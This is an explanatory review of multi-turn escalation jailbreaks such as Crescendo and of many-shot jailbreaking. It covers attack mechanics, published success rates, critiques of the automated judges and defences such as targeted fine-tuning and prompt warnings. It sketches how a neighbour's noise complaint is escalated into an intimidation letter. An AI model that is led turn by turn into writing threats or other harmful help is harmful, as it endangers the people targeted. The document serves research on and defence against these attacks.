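# Multi-turn escalation jailbreaks in which the whole conversation stays visible to the model

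## What is an escalation jailbreak, and what does the model see at each turn?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI chat model so that it gives help its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks disguise the request, for example by writing it in code or presenting it as role-play. In an escalation jailbreak, the user starts with something harmless and moves in small steps, within a single conversation, to a request that the model would refuse if it came first. A many-shot jailbreak puts many invented examples of a compliant assistant into one long prompt, followed by the real request.

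In both attacks, the model's input still includes the steps that led to the harmful answer when the model writes it. That input seems to contain everything needed to detect where the conversation is going, but the model often goes along anyway. Whether this amounts to a split in the model's knowledge, and whether blame makes any sense here, depends on what the input contains each time the model answers.

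### How a chat model answers

Chat software gives the impression of a partner who remembers. The model underneath carries nothing over from one answer to the next. OpenAI's guide for developers calls each request to its models independent and stateless, and explains that a developer who wants a conversation must send the earlier messages again along with the new one, the model's own replies included. Developers can leave this chore to OpenAI's servers and pass only a reference to the previous reply. The old text still goes in, and OpenAI bills every earlier input token in the chain as input once more. (A token is the unit in which models process text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one.)

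A model's context is all the text it reads when it produces its next answer. A turn is one user message and the model's answer to it. A session is one conversation whose earlier turns go back to the model each time it answers. A conversation that someone resumes a week later on another device is still the same session if the service feeds the old turns back. The trajectory is the sequence of turns in a session, read as a whole.

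Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 45 methods for attacking models over several turns, write the process down formally. For a single conversation it comes to two lines:

r(t) ~ V( · | q(t), H(t−1) )

H(t) = H(t−1) ∪ { (q(t), r(t)) }

Here q(t) is the user's message at turn t, r(t) is the answer, V is the model and H(t−1) is the history of all earlier turns. In the top line, the answer depends on both the new message and the full history. The bottom line adds the finished turn to the history. H(0) is whatever was in the context before the user's first message, typically a system prompt with the developer's standing instructions.

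The tilde means that the model samples its answer from a range of possible ones, so the same transcript can produce a refusal on one try and compliance on another. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a judge rules that the model gave the harmful help. Because r(t) joins the history, whatever the model writes at turn 2, including any concession, is part of its input at turn 3.

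### Refusal training and what a jailbreak gets around

A model first learns to predict text from a vast amount of internet writing, and it picks up harmful abilities along with useful ones. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the usual next steps. Developers fine-tune the model on a smaller set of ideal answers, then collect human comparisons between answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its scores as the reward in another round of training. Refusal training is the part of this work that teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

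Safety training teaches a model a tendency to refuse but leaves its underlying ability mostly intact, so an attacker can still recover that ability. NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to circumvent restrictions on a model's outputs, such as refusal. It describes two general weaknesses that manual jailbreaks exploit. One is a mismatch in coverage, where the model can understand an input that its safety training didn't prepare it for. The other is a conflict between the goals of following the user's instructions and refusing.

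NIST does not classify escalation under either heading, but escalation plausibly draws on both. A request that makes sense only after several friendly turns looks different from a direct request, in which the user asks for the same harmful thing plainly in a single message with no preparation. A helpful assistant also normally finishes work already under way.

### Crescendo

The best-known version is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described in April 2024 in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. They tested it by hand on the leading chat models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude 3, and it succeeded on nearly every task they tried. Those models are now several generations old.

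Earlier jailbreaks tended to contain recognizable text. Some added a string of characters that a computer search had tuned to break the model's refusal, and others added instructions telling the model to play a character without rules. Once such text is known, a filter on incoming messages can look for it. An input filter has much less to detect in Crescendo, because the user's messages are ordinary requests in ordinary language. Crescendo also requires no access to the model's inner workings, only the ability to hold a conversation with it.

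The attack opens with a general, harmless question related to the eventual target. Each later message asks for a little more than the last. The messages also build on what the model has already written, by picking out a point from its answer or asking it to rework its own draft, so the user hardly has to mention the target. Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" tactic, in which people who agree to something small become more likely to agree to something larger. They also automated the attack by having a second language model read each reply and write the next message in response.

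NIST credits Crescendo with introducing the adaptive multi-turn attack, in which each message responds to what the model just said. That credit needs a small qualification, since Russinovich and colleagues compare Crescendo with other multi-turn methods, including one in which a language model writes all the user's messages in advance. Crescendo differed from these methods by relying on the target model's own replies.

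### A mild case in four turns

Suppose a user wants a letter that will frighten a neighbour into moving out. As a direct request, this would probably meet a refusal.

At turn 1 the user asks what neighbours most often quarrel about, and the model lists topics such as noise, parking and hedges. At turn 2 the user mentions noise from next door and asks for a polite letter of complaint, which the model writes. At turn 3 the user asks for a firmer version that mentions when the neighbour leaves home and returns. This could be innocent, since the noise might start when she gets home each night, and the model revises the draft. At turn 4 the user asks for another version in the same direction, but much stronger. The model writes a letter telling the neighbour that somebody is tracking her movements and that life in her house is about to get worse.

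Taken alone, the fourth message is a remark about tone that could apply to a cover letter or a restaurant review. The user never typed the word "frighten". The threat comes from combining the message with the draft that the model wrote at turn 3.

At turn 4, the context contains H(3), which is the first three user messages and their answers, followed by the fourth user message. Anyone who read it from the top would see a complaint about noise turn into intimidation, probably by turn 3.

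### The many-shot jailbreak

In the same month, Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) described an attack that imitates a long conversation within a single prompt. The attacker writes a dialogue in which a user asks a series of harmful questions and an assistant readily answers each one, then adds the real question at the end. The models still refused when there were only a handful of invented exchanges, but tended to answer when there were a very large number (Anthropic tested up to 256). The attack became practical only because context windows, the limits on how much text a model can process at once, had grown from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models.

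In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) sent the whole dialogue as a single query, so the model had not agreed to any of the earlier requests in it. In the notation above, t equals 1 and the history is empty or holds only a system prompt. The researchers also put the exchanges in random order, so the requests do not steadily escalate. Any pressure on the model comes from the repeated pattern of compliance.

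In a many-shot prompt, someone else made up the earlier answers attributed to the assistant, whereas in a real session the model produced them. A stateless model cannot check those answers against its own record of what it said, because it has only the transcript that arrives with the request. Anil and colleagues point out that the ordinary chat applications of 2024 offered some protection because users could not insert fake histories into them. The basic form of the attack needed the programming interface that developers use.

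### Who can see what

An escalation jailbreak is hard to spot one message at a time but much easier in the full transcript. Li and colleagues account for this in their review by separating levels of observation scope, meaning how much a model or monitor can inspect. A turn-level monitor inspects only the current message, the answer, or their immediate surroundings. A session-level monitor inspects the full history of one conversation, and a cross-session monitor can link several conversations and examine them together.

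The last level matters because of the split-session attack, which spreads parts of a harmful task over separate sessions. In the neighbour case, one session might produce a stern complaint and another a timetable of somebody's comings and goings, which the user would then combine outside both sessions. Each session has its own history, so H(t−1) in one never contains what the other produced.

| Attack | Where the harmful aim shows | Scope a monitor needs | What the answering model reads |
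|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | In the message itself | Turn | The message |
| Many-shot jailbreak | In one very long message | Turn | The entire message, invented exchanges included |
| Escalation jailbreak | In the trajectory | Session | Every earlier turn, plus the new message |
| Split-session attack | In the combined outputs, outside any one session | Cross-session | Its own session only |

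Li and colleagues define these levels for a monitor, a safety mechanism that checks the conversation from outside. The last column applies them to the model that writes the answers. During an escalation, that model automatically has session-level scope because its input is the conversation history. A filter that checks only the newest message has less information than the model it protects.

Li and colleagues exclude single prompts with fabricated dialogues from their review, so the entry for the many-shot jailbreak extends their scheme. The whole attack arrives in one query, so a monitor that inspects that query in full can see all of it. They classify Crescendo at session level because it escalates through dialogue, and also at turn level because it adjusts its strategy to the model's replies. They say that both kinds of attack commonly require session-level observation, which fits how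 Crescendo works.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, describes Crescendo as a series of requests in which no single turn looks unsafe, and concludes that a detector has to reason over the dialogue history. This is convincing for the user's messages but less so for the model's answers, because by the end the answer may explicitly contain what the attacker wanted. On two of the ten tasks that Russinovich and colleagues tried by hand against Gemini Pro, the attack succeeded but triggered a filter on the finished output. A check on a single turn can therefore catch some escalations at the final turn, provided it reads the answer as well as the question.

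### How far "everything stays visible" holds

A long conversation can outgrow the model's context window. OpenAI's guide gives a limit of 128,000 tokens for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million for many of its current models. Some products shorten the history before it reaches the limit. On paid plans with code execution switched on, Claude summarises earlier messages to make room, though the service keeps the full history for reference. Dartmouth's *Chat Compaction* describes a university chat service that can also replace a long conversation with a summary, at a threshold the user chooses. A summary of the neighbour conversation might well record that the user wanted a firm letter about noise but omit how its purpose gradually changed.

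The context window's size limit matters little for the attacks described here. Anthropic's help page equates 200,000 tokens with roughly 500 pages, and a four-turn conversation fills a few pages. Even the many-shot prompts that Anil and colleagues used to request harmful help, at about 70,000 tokens, fit easily into a current window.

Even a short session can have other gaps. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and according to OpenAI's guide, that reasoning carries over to later turns only in some set-ups. A model might write in its reasoning at turn 3 that the request for the neighbour's timetable is a little strange, then write the letter anyway. At turn 4, its context could include the letter but not that reasoning. Chat interfaces also often let users edit earlier messages, and Russinovich and colleagues did so in most of their manual trials when a model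 refused. The edited transcript no longer contains the refusal.

Text that is present in the conversation does not necessarily affect the model's answer. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that Crescendo exploits a tendency of language models to follow patterns and to favour recent text, especially text they wrote themselves. Li and colleagues name similar weaknesses, including recency bias and "instruction drift", in which earlier instructions have less influence as a conversation goes on. They take these from earlier work. Their own experiments compare how often differently organised attacks succeed, which is only indirect evidence of how a model uses the first turn when it writes its fourth answer.

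Still, the model in the neighbour case must be using some of the history. The last message asks for more of the same, so the model has to draw on turns 2 and 3 to write the neighbour a harsher letter that includes her comings and goings. The transcript therefore affects what the letter says, but it may not have a comparable effect on whether the model agrees to write it.

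## How much more often does escalation succeed than a direct request?

If the earlier turns change whether a model agrees to help, the same harmful request should succeed more often at the end of an escalation than on its own. Li and colleagues compared the two on four models. GPT-4o gave harmful help on 12% of their test requests when they were sent alone and on 71% after an escalation. They also tested a middle condition, in which the attacker reworded and resent the request after each refusal.

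| Model | Direct request | Repeated rephrasing | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

The requests come from JailbreakBench, a public list of 100 harmful tasks that many research groups use. In the direct condition, the model received each request once, with no earlier messages. In the rephrasing condition, a second language model reworded the request up to ten times but added no harmless build-up. In the escalation condition, Li and colleagues used Foot-in-the-Door, a published method that starts with safe topics related to the target question, moves gradually to more sensitive ones, and then asks the question itself, with a limit of ten turns. GPT-4o scored every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a request counted as a success if any answer in the conversation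 scored at least 4.

In the neighbour case, the last message looked harmless and the threat came from the draft it referred to. Here the conversation leads up to the target question itself, so the final request is the same as in the direct condition and the main difference is the text before it.

Rephrased requests succeeded 2 to 6 percentage points more often than direct requests, and escalation succeeded 39 to 62 points more often. Escalation succeeded about twice as often as a direct request on DeepSeek-V3 and almost nine times as often on Llama-3.3-70B, although the gain in points was the same on both. The ratio tends to be higher for models that refuse direct requests well, because they start from a lower success rate.

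All four models date from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often escalation succeeds against current models. They are more useful for working out what causes the gap.

### Ten turns or ten tries?

Some of the gap could be luck, because a longer conversation gives the attacker more chances. A model samples its answers, so a request that fails once might succeed the next time. The direct request was tried only once, while an escalation counted as a success if any answer within ten turns was harmful.

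A rough calculation makes this objection look strong. Suppose every request has the same chance p of getting harmful help each time someone sends it in a fresh session. The chance of at least one success in n tries is then:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For GPT-4o, p is 0.12, so the formula gives 72% for ten tries, compared with 71% for escalation. It gives 98% for Llama-3 (escalation reached 96%), over 99% for DeepSeek-V3 (82%) and 40% for Llama-3.3-70B (44%). On these assumptions, an attacker who sent the plain request in ten fresh sessions would succeed about as often as one who escalated, and considerably more often on DeepSeek-V3.

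The assumptions favour the objection, however, because GPT-4o is probably much more likely to refuse some requests than others. If it always answered the same 12 requests and always refused the other 88, ten tries at each would still succeed on only 12%. The true figure for ten fresh tries lies between 12% and 72%. An escalation also contains fewer than ten real tries, since its opening turns contain no harmful request.

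In the rephrasing condition, up to ten rewordings of the direct request raised the success rate against GPT-4o to only 18%. But the retries seem to have taken place inside one conversation, which Li and colleagues describe as comparable in length to the escalation. If so, each new wording arrived with the earlier refusals still in the context, which probably made the model more likely to refuse again. The result shows that repeating a request within one session achieves little, but not how often an attacker would succeed by starting a new session each time. Testing that would require sending each direct request ten times in fresh sessions and scoring the answers with the same judge.

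*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead reduced the attacker's number of chances. It ran five multi-turn attacks against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two sizes of Llama-3, using 159 harmful tasks from another public set, HarmBench. An attacker with a large budget had up to 50 exchanges with the model, while one with a small budget had at most 10, could retry any turn no more than three times, and could not restart a failed conversation.

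The smaller budget hardly changed Crescendo's success rate, which went from 74% to 79% on GPT-4o and from 24% to 25% on GPT-5. Foot-in-the-Door's rate fell by at most 7.5 points on any model. The other three attacks depend more on backtracking or switching to a new approach when one fails, and their rates fell by between 12 and 36 points.

For those three attacks, the published success rate partly measures how long the attacker was willing to search. This explanation is much weaker for Crescendo. If repeated chances were the main reason it succeeded, removing up to four-fifths of them should have lowered its success rate. Zhang and colleagues had no direct-request condition, so their experiment can't show how ten plain requests would have compared with ten turns of Crescendo. The objection is still serious for Li and colleagues' exact percentages, but repeated chances probably don't explain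 the whole effect.

### Does the conversation have to escalate?

Li and colleagues tested whether any long enough conversation weakens a model's refusals, even without gradual escalation. They put each of 50 harmful questions at the end of a series of other questions, which a published dataset had already graded by how malicious they were.

The experiment used three kinds of lead-in, all with the same number of turns. In one, the questions became steadily more malicious. In another, the attacker kept reusing mild questions. In the third, questions with different levels of maliciousness came in shuffled order.

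| Model | Rising | Mild, repeated | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

On Llama-3, the rising order succeeded on 82% of the questions. The other two arrangements had just as many turns but succeeded on less than half, so length alone cannot explain the difference.

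The evidence from the other six models is weaker. Li and colleagues write that the rising order gave the strongest results on every model, but it only tied with the repeated mild questions on both Vicunas and with the shuffled questions on Mistral. Each of the 50 questions is worth two percentage points. The rising order led by two or three questions on Qwen2, and it beat shuffling by three on Gemma. Llama-3 is the only model on which escalation beat both alternatives by a wide margin.

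Some of these ties carry little information, because no other arrangement can beat a 100% success rate. On both Vicuna models, shuffling ruined the attack, so the order clearly mattered, yet mild questions worked just as well as escalation. Gemma showed nearly the reverse pattern. Shuffling worked almost as well as the rising order, and repetition did much worse. It is hard to find one explanation of escalation that fits all seven models.

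The gains that Li and colleagues report for each arrangement suggest that the success rate on Llama-3 started at or near zero. If so, a run of mild questions alone raised the rate to 46% even on this model, more than half of the way to 82%.

The paper's formal conclusion is more cautious than its description of the results. It concludes that the advantage is consistent with a contribution from how the attacker organises the conversation, beyond the amount of context. That seems right. Order matters on some models, but the experiment does not establish that steady escalation is generally necessary, and it used only older open models, which may not resemble the ones people use now.

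### What a judge counts as success

Every figure so far depends on an automated judge, usually another language model, that classifies whether an answer gave harmful help. This is difficult in a conversation because a model might refuse the final request after supplying most of the useful information two turns earlier. It might also write something that sounds alarming but contains nothing anyone could use. Judges use different standards for what counts as harmful, and researchers who propose an attack often choose the judge that scores it.

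To measure how much the choice of judge matters, Zhang and colleagues took the large-budget results, originally scored by each attack's own judge, and counted a success only if three different judges agreed. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6% on GPT-4o and from 71.1% to 12.0% on GPT-5. Most of its apparent successes had passed one permissive judge but failed at least one of the others. Crescendo's rate fell much less, from 74.2% to 64.8% on GPT-4o and from 24.1% to 19.0% on GPT-5.

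This matters for Li and colleagues' main comparison because they used Foot-in-the-Door as their escalation method. They replaced its permissive original judge with GPT-4o, which followed JailbreakBench's standard instructions but scored its own answers in one of the four rows. Their 71% success rate for GPT-4o falls between the two rates that Zhang and colleagues obtained for the same attack on the same model. The lower of those, under the strict rule, was 17.6%, about the same as the 18% that Li and colleagues recorded for simple rephrasing.

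This doesn't show that the gap disappears, because a stricter panel would presumably lower the rephrasing and direct rates as well, and the two teams used different sets of requests. Li and colleagues also applied the same judge to all three conditions, which gives the comparison some protection, and would protect it fully if the judge's mistakes were equally common in each. But answers at the end of an escalation may well be vaguer or only partly harmful, and a lenient judge would then overstate escalation's success in particular. The direction of their result is believable, but its size is much less certain.

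The strict figures are probably too low, because requiring unanimity excludes a real success if a single judge misses it. Even with both the strict rule and the small budget, Crescendo succeeded on 67% of tasks with GPT-4o, 64% with the larger Llama-3 and 46% with the smaller one. Li and colleagues found success rates of 12% for direct requests to GPT-4o and 18% for reworded ones. The comparison is loose because the tasks and judges differ, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by differences in scoring.

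GPT-5 resisted far better. Under the same strict conditions, Crescendo reached 18% and the best of the five attacks reached 25%.

### Newer models

In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models with private weights. Across the models, success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The difference between the two rates varied widely from model to model.

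| Model | Single prompts | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Multi-turn attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 nine times as often as single prompts did, although three-quarters of the multi-turn attacks still failed. The multi-turn success rate against Grok fell by about half when the testers turned its reasoning on. Multi-turn attacks succeeded much less often than single prompts against both Amazon models in the table and a third, Nova Lite.

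Part of the explanation may be that Cisco's single prompts were not direct requests. The testers deliberately included many prompts with high success rates, and many of these disguised the request. A model that often misses a disguised request in a single message could easily still resist attacks spread over a conversation. The multi-turn attacks also used five different strategies, including role-play. Crescendo-type attacks succeeded 20.04% of the time across all 15 models, the lowest rate of the five. Conley and Chang call their design "comparative rather than causal". Their figures support testing both kinds of attack, but they don't isolate how much escalation changes a given request's chance of success.

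Cisco also counted successes differently from Li and colleagues. Its rate is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, with nearly five attacks per conversation, whereas Li and colleagues counted a request as successful if any answer to it was harmful. Cisco sells security products for AI systems, and findings of widespread weakness help to sell them. This makes independent replication more valuable, though it is not a reason to discard the numbers.

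*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) reported much higher success rates for ten models from eight developers. TEMPEST is an automated attack that runs several conversations with the model in parallel, drops those that are going badly and continues the rest. On the 100 JailbreakBench tasks, it succeeded 96% to 100% of the time against six models, including Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.1, and 42% to 78% of the time against the other four.

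Much of this is weak evidence about long conversations. The six most vulnerable models complied after an average of 1.0 to 3.6 turns, and Mistral Large 3 complied at the first message every time. A success on the first message is a single-turn attack. Against the more resistant models, the attacker made many attempts. It sent GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, about 80 messages per harmful task to reach a 78% success rate. Young included no direct requests for comparison.

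The judging adds more doubt. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks, judged the answers and was one of the targets. Young checked 500 conversations with a second judge, which agreed with DeepSeek on 78.8% of them. In 74 of the 106 disagreements, DeepSeek was the judge that labelled the answer harmful. A judge that applies that label too readily inflates the success rate, although Young calls the tendency conservative and argues that it strengthens the findings. If the second judge was right every time, DeepSeek overcounted by about 8 percentage points. The average rate would still be high, but small differences between models are meaningless.

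Developers now also run multi-turn tests and describe the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model gave undesirable answers to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. As in Cisco's results, single-turn performance did not predict multi-turn performance.

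In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like the previous model, Opus 4.8, in multi-turn conversations, except that it tended to write longer and more detailed answers than was desirable in some conversations about harm reduction. The instructions that Anthropic adds on its own chat site improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both kinds of test. Cisco tested models without such instructions, so its rates may overstate how often attacks succeed against the finished products.

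These verdicts compare a new model with an older one, so they don't measure how much more often escalation succeeds than a direct request. They are also a limited record of progress, because the tests change. In June, Anthropic revised its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with how attackers behave. The revision made the tests more realistic but comparisons over time less exact.

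### Long conversations without an attacker

A conversation can drift towards something harmful without anyone planning it, for example when a lonely or distressed person talks to a model for hours. If refusals weaken in conversations like that, escalation jailbreaks exploit a weakness that mostly affects users who weren't looking for it.

Some of OpenAI's tests come close to this case. In May 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant in simulated extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. But the simulated users were adversarial, so even a poor result would not show what happens when a user isn't trying to steer the model.

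The previous month, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on real conversations. It took a broadly representative sample of user traffic with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each conversation, and estimated how often the result contained disallowed content. Presumably few of those users were attempting a jailbreak. The overall rate also combines short and long conversations, so we can't tell from it whether the long ones contained disallowed content more often.

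The method would also miss any concessions that GPT-5.5 might have made gradually over the earlier turns, because GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote those answers and GPT-5.5 wrote only the final one. In a real session, a model builds on its own earlier concessions.

A researcher could isolate the effect of length by placing the same final request after a few ordinary turns and after many, then comparing how often the model refuses. Li and colleagues roughly approximated this test with repeated mild questions, which reached a 46% success rate on Llama-3 without escalating. However, the conversation still ended with a harmful request, and the model dates from 2024. The result is a reason to suspect that ordinary long conversations can weaken refusals, but it is fairly thin evidence that they do so in the models people use today.

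## How does a long run of examples in one prompt lead a model to comply?

A many-shot jailbreak works because language models are good at picking up patterns from examples, which is also one of the main reasons people find them useful.

### In-context learning

If a prompt lists twenty English words, each followed by its French translation, and ends with an English word alone, a capable model will supply the French word without being asked to translate. This is in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, stay the same. The effect ends once the examples leave the context.

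Models usually perform tasks better when the prompt contains more examples. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave models hundreds or thousands of examples instead of a handful and found significant gains on a wide variety of tasks.

In a many-shot jailbreak, the model picks up a pattern of compliance from the examples in the prompt. Anil and colleagues at Anthropic were the first to describe the attack with a long run of examples, though they credit earlier researchers who had tried it with only a few. Their main target was Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time, which refused after five examples but not after 256. The researchers also asked five models from four developers yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy. About 128 examples were enough to make all five answer as someone with those traits would.

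Anthropic found that as the number of examples grew, performance on harmless tasks improved along a curve similar to that of the jailbreak's success rate. This is some evidence that the jailbreak uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, a developer might struggle to remove the jailbreak without damaging in-context learning.

### The scaling law

A success rate is a blunt way to follow this process, because it can stay near zero until the attack begins to work. Anthropic therefore also measured how likely the model was to produce a particular harmful answer, a figure that can rise well before any such answer appears. On every task, the measurements roughly followed a power law:

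average of −log P(harmful answer | n examples) = C · n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model assigns to a specific harmful answer after reading n examples. Its negative logarithm is the negative log-likelihood, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. At zero nats, the model is certain to give that answer, and each extra nat means the answer is about 2.7 times less likely.

C sets how high the curve starts, the exponent α sets how fast it falls as n grows, and K is the floor it approaches. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, where C determines the intercept and α determines the slope.

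Suppose C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0. The negative log-probability of the harmful answer is then 4 nats after one example, 1 nat after 16 and 0.25 nats after 256, which correspond to probabilities of about 2%, 37% and 78%. Each sixteenfold increase in the number of examples cuts the negative log-probability to a quarter.

These percentages measure the probability of one answer's exact wording, so they are not attack success rates, where a judge would count any harmful answer as a success. For insulting replies, Anthropic's values were above 100 nats, which means the probability of any one exact reply was practically zero. Claude 2.0 still insulted users once the prompt was long enough, because a vast number of different insults were possible. The curve shows which way the examples push the model and how fast, but not how often the model complies.

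### Intercept and exponent

Anthropic followed the curve through the two usual stages of safety training, supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning. Both raised the intercept, so harmful answers became less likely at the start. Neither reduced the exponent, and each further example helped the attacker as much as before. (One figure caption in the paper has the intercept falling, but the main text has it rising, which is what a less likely answer requires.)

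The researchers then trained models on attack prompts containing up to ten examples, each prompt followed by a harmless answer. The intercept rose again, and the exponent barely changed.

The invented case shows why this matters. Below, one defence doubles C and another halves α.

| Examples | C = 4, α = 0.5 | C doubled to 8 | α halved to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.03% | 2% |
| 16 | 37% | 14% | 14% |
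| 256 | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 4,096 | 94% | 88% | 61% |

With K = 0, an attacker needs (C/L)^(1/α) examples to reduce the negative log-likelihood of a compliant response to L nats. In the original case, it takes 256 examples to reach 0.25 nats, which corresponds to a 78% probability of that response. Doubling C raises the number to 1,024, while halving α raises it to 65,536, the square of 256.

A higher intercept therefore means that an attack needs more examples to succeed. That may be enough for a model with a short context window, as Anthropic acknowledges, but it helps less with the much longer windows of current models. A lasting defence would have to bring α close to zero or raise the floor K. With K at 2, for example, the probability in this case could never exceed 14%. Anthropic saw no significant shift in K during training either.

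All this assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the few hundred examples Anthropic tested. In the same experiments, larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have higher exponents, so the researchers worried that the problem would get worse as models got larger.

### Training that flattened the curve

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) got a more encouraging result. It repeated the attack on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and found the same power-law pattern. Panickssery had also worked on the original paper, so the replication isn't fully independent.

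They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 training examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal or a polite reply, and others were normal conversations. The slope became much flatter on all four test sets and disappeared on some. After 48 examples of an assistant insulting users, the original model replied appropriately 3% to 4% of the time, and the fine-tuned model 97% to 100%. On one set of harmful questions, appropriate replies rose from about 55% to 98%.

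Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference between their result and Anthropic's to their training data. Half of their attack prompts used invented labels in place of the usual markers separating user and assistant text, and they write that without these labels the retrained model did not generalise beyond its training set. But the two teams also tested their models differently. Anthropic trained on attacks with up to ten examples and tested on attacks with up to 30, so the model had to resist attacks longer than any it had seen in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 examples for insults and 49 for harmful questions, then tested on no more than 48. A model could pass their test without having learned to resist much longer attacks.

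They also estimated that, on one set of harmful questions, the retrained model would start to fail at roughly 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this out of reach because they put the model's context window at 8,192 tokens. However, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* If the projection is right, the defence could fail well within the model's actual context window.

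The retraining did little damage elsewhere. Ackerman and Panickssery gave the retrained model strings of ones and zeros with the matching strings of "odd" and "even", and no instructions, so it could learn the task only from the examples. It did as well as before, and it also refused fewer harmless requests. The main drawback was in ordinary conversations, where AI judges rated the original model's replies better more than half the time and the retrained model's better about a fifth of the time. At least at these lengths, retraining can make a model much harder to jailbreak with examples while leaving it able to learn from them.

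### Changing the prompt

A developer can also add text to each incoming prompt without changing the model. Anthropic tested this against a 205-example attack that succeeded on 61% of requests involving deception. Putting a few refusals before the prompt only reduced the rate to 54%. A plain warning about jailbreaks before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%.

Position may explain much of that gap. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested adding a single harmful request, paired with a refusal, to the prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without this addition, 58% with it at the start of the prompt, and 4.2% with it at the end. On one set of harmless but alarming-looking requests, refusals rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%.

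The same addition cut Crescendo's success rate to exactly 0.0% on all four models and both sets of tasks. Such a uniform result needs independent confirmation. The paper is also inconsistent about how many examples its attacks used. It attributes its main results to 32 examples, but elsewhere reports the same 63.5% for Llama with 64.

Chen and colleagues also tested the attack on larger commercial models. It succeeded on about 10% of HarmBench tasks against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Crescendo, which escalates gradually, succeeded on 46% and 57% of the same tasks. The larger models were not easier to jailbreak with examples, contrary to what one would expect from Anthropic's exponents, although developers have had time to train against a published attack.

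The study appeared in May 2026 but included no model released that year. Published tests of many-shot jailbreaking seem to lag well behind current models, so it is unclear how well those models resist it.

### Does it matter what the examples contain?

If the model learns from the examples, their content should affect whether it complies. Kim and colleagues tested this with 50 clearly harmful questions on Llama and Qwen models. Before asking each question, they filled the prompt with harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges, ordinary prose or meaningless placeholder text.

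On the Llama models, harmless exchanges worked at least as well as harmful ones, and the meaningless text often did too. Kim and colleagues conclude that the context's length is the main factor and its content matters little.

This conclusion is too strong, because every prompt in these comparisons also opened with an instruction that gave the model a malicious role. When the researchers replaced that instruction with a safe one, the models mostly resisted, and attack success rose mainly near the maximum length. The comparisons show that filler can weaken a model's resistance to a jailbreak already in the prompt, but not that a long stretch of meaningless text is enough by itself.

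As length increased, success also rose early, fell, and rose again near the limit, which is hard to reconcile with a smooth power law. Different measures may explain part of the mismatch, since Kim and colleagues counted harmful answers and Anthropic mostly tracked likelihoods.

Their most informative comparison used Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before tuning, harmful examples made the model comply more often and harmless ones did not, as in-context learning would predict. After tuning, the model resisted harmful examples better but became more vulnerable to harmless ones. Perhaps safety training teaches a model to resist a run of harmful exchanges without making its refusals reliable in long prompts generally. The success of mild lead-in questions in Li and colleagues' dialogues suggests a similar weakness.

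So a long run of examples probably leads to compliance through at least two effects. The model learns a pattern from the examples, and a long context can weaken refusals whatever it contains. How much each effect contributes probably varies with the model and its training.

### Harm in plain sight

Disguise can't explain why a model complies with a many-shot prompt, because the first invented exchange already contains a harmful question and a harmful answer, and the final request is as blunt as a direct request. In the neighbour case, each message had an innocent reading, so the model could have missed the harmful purpose for several turns.

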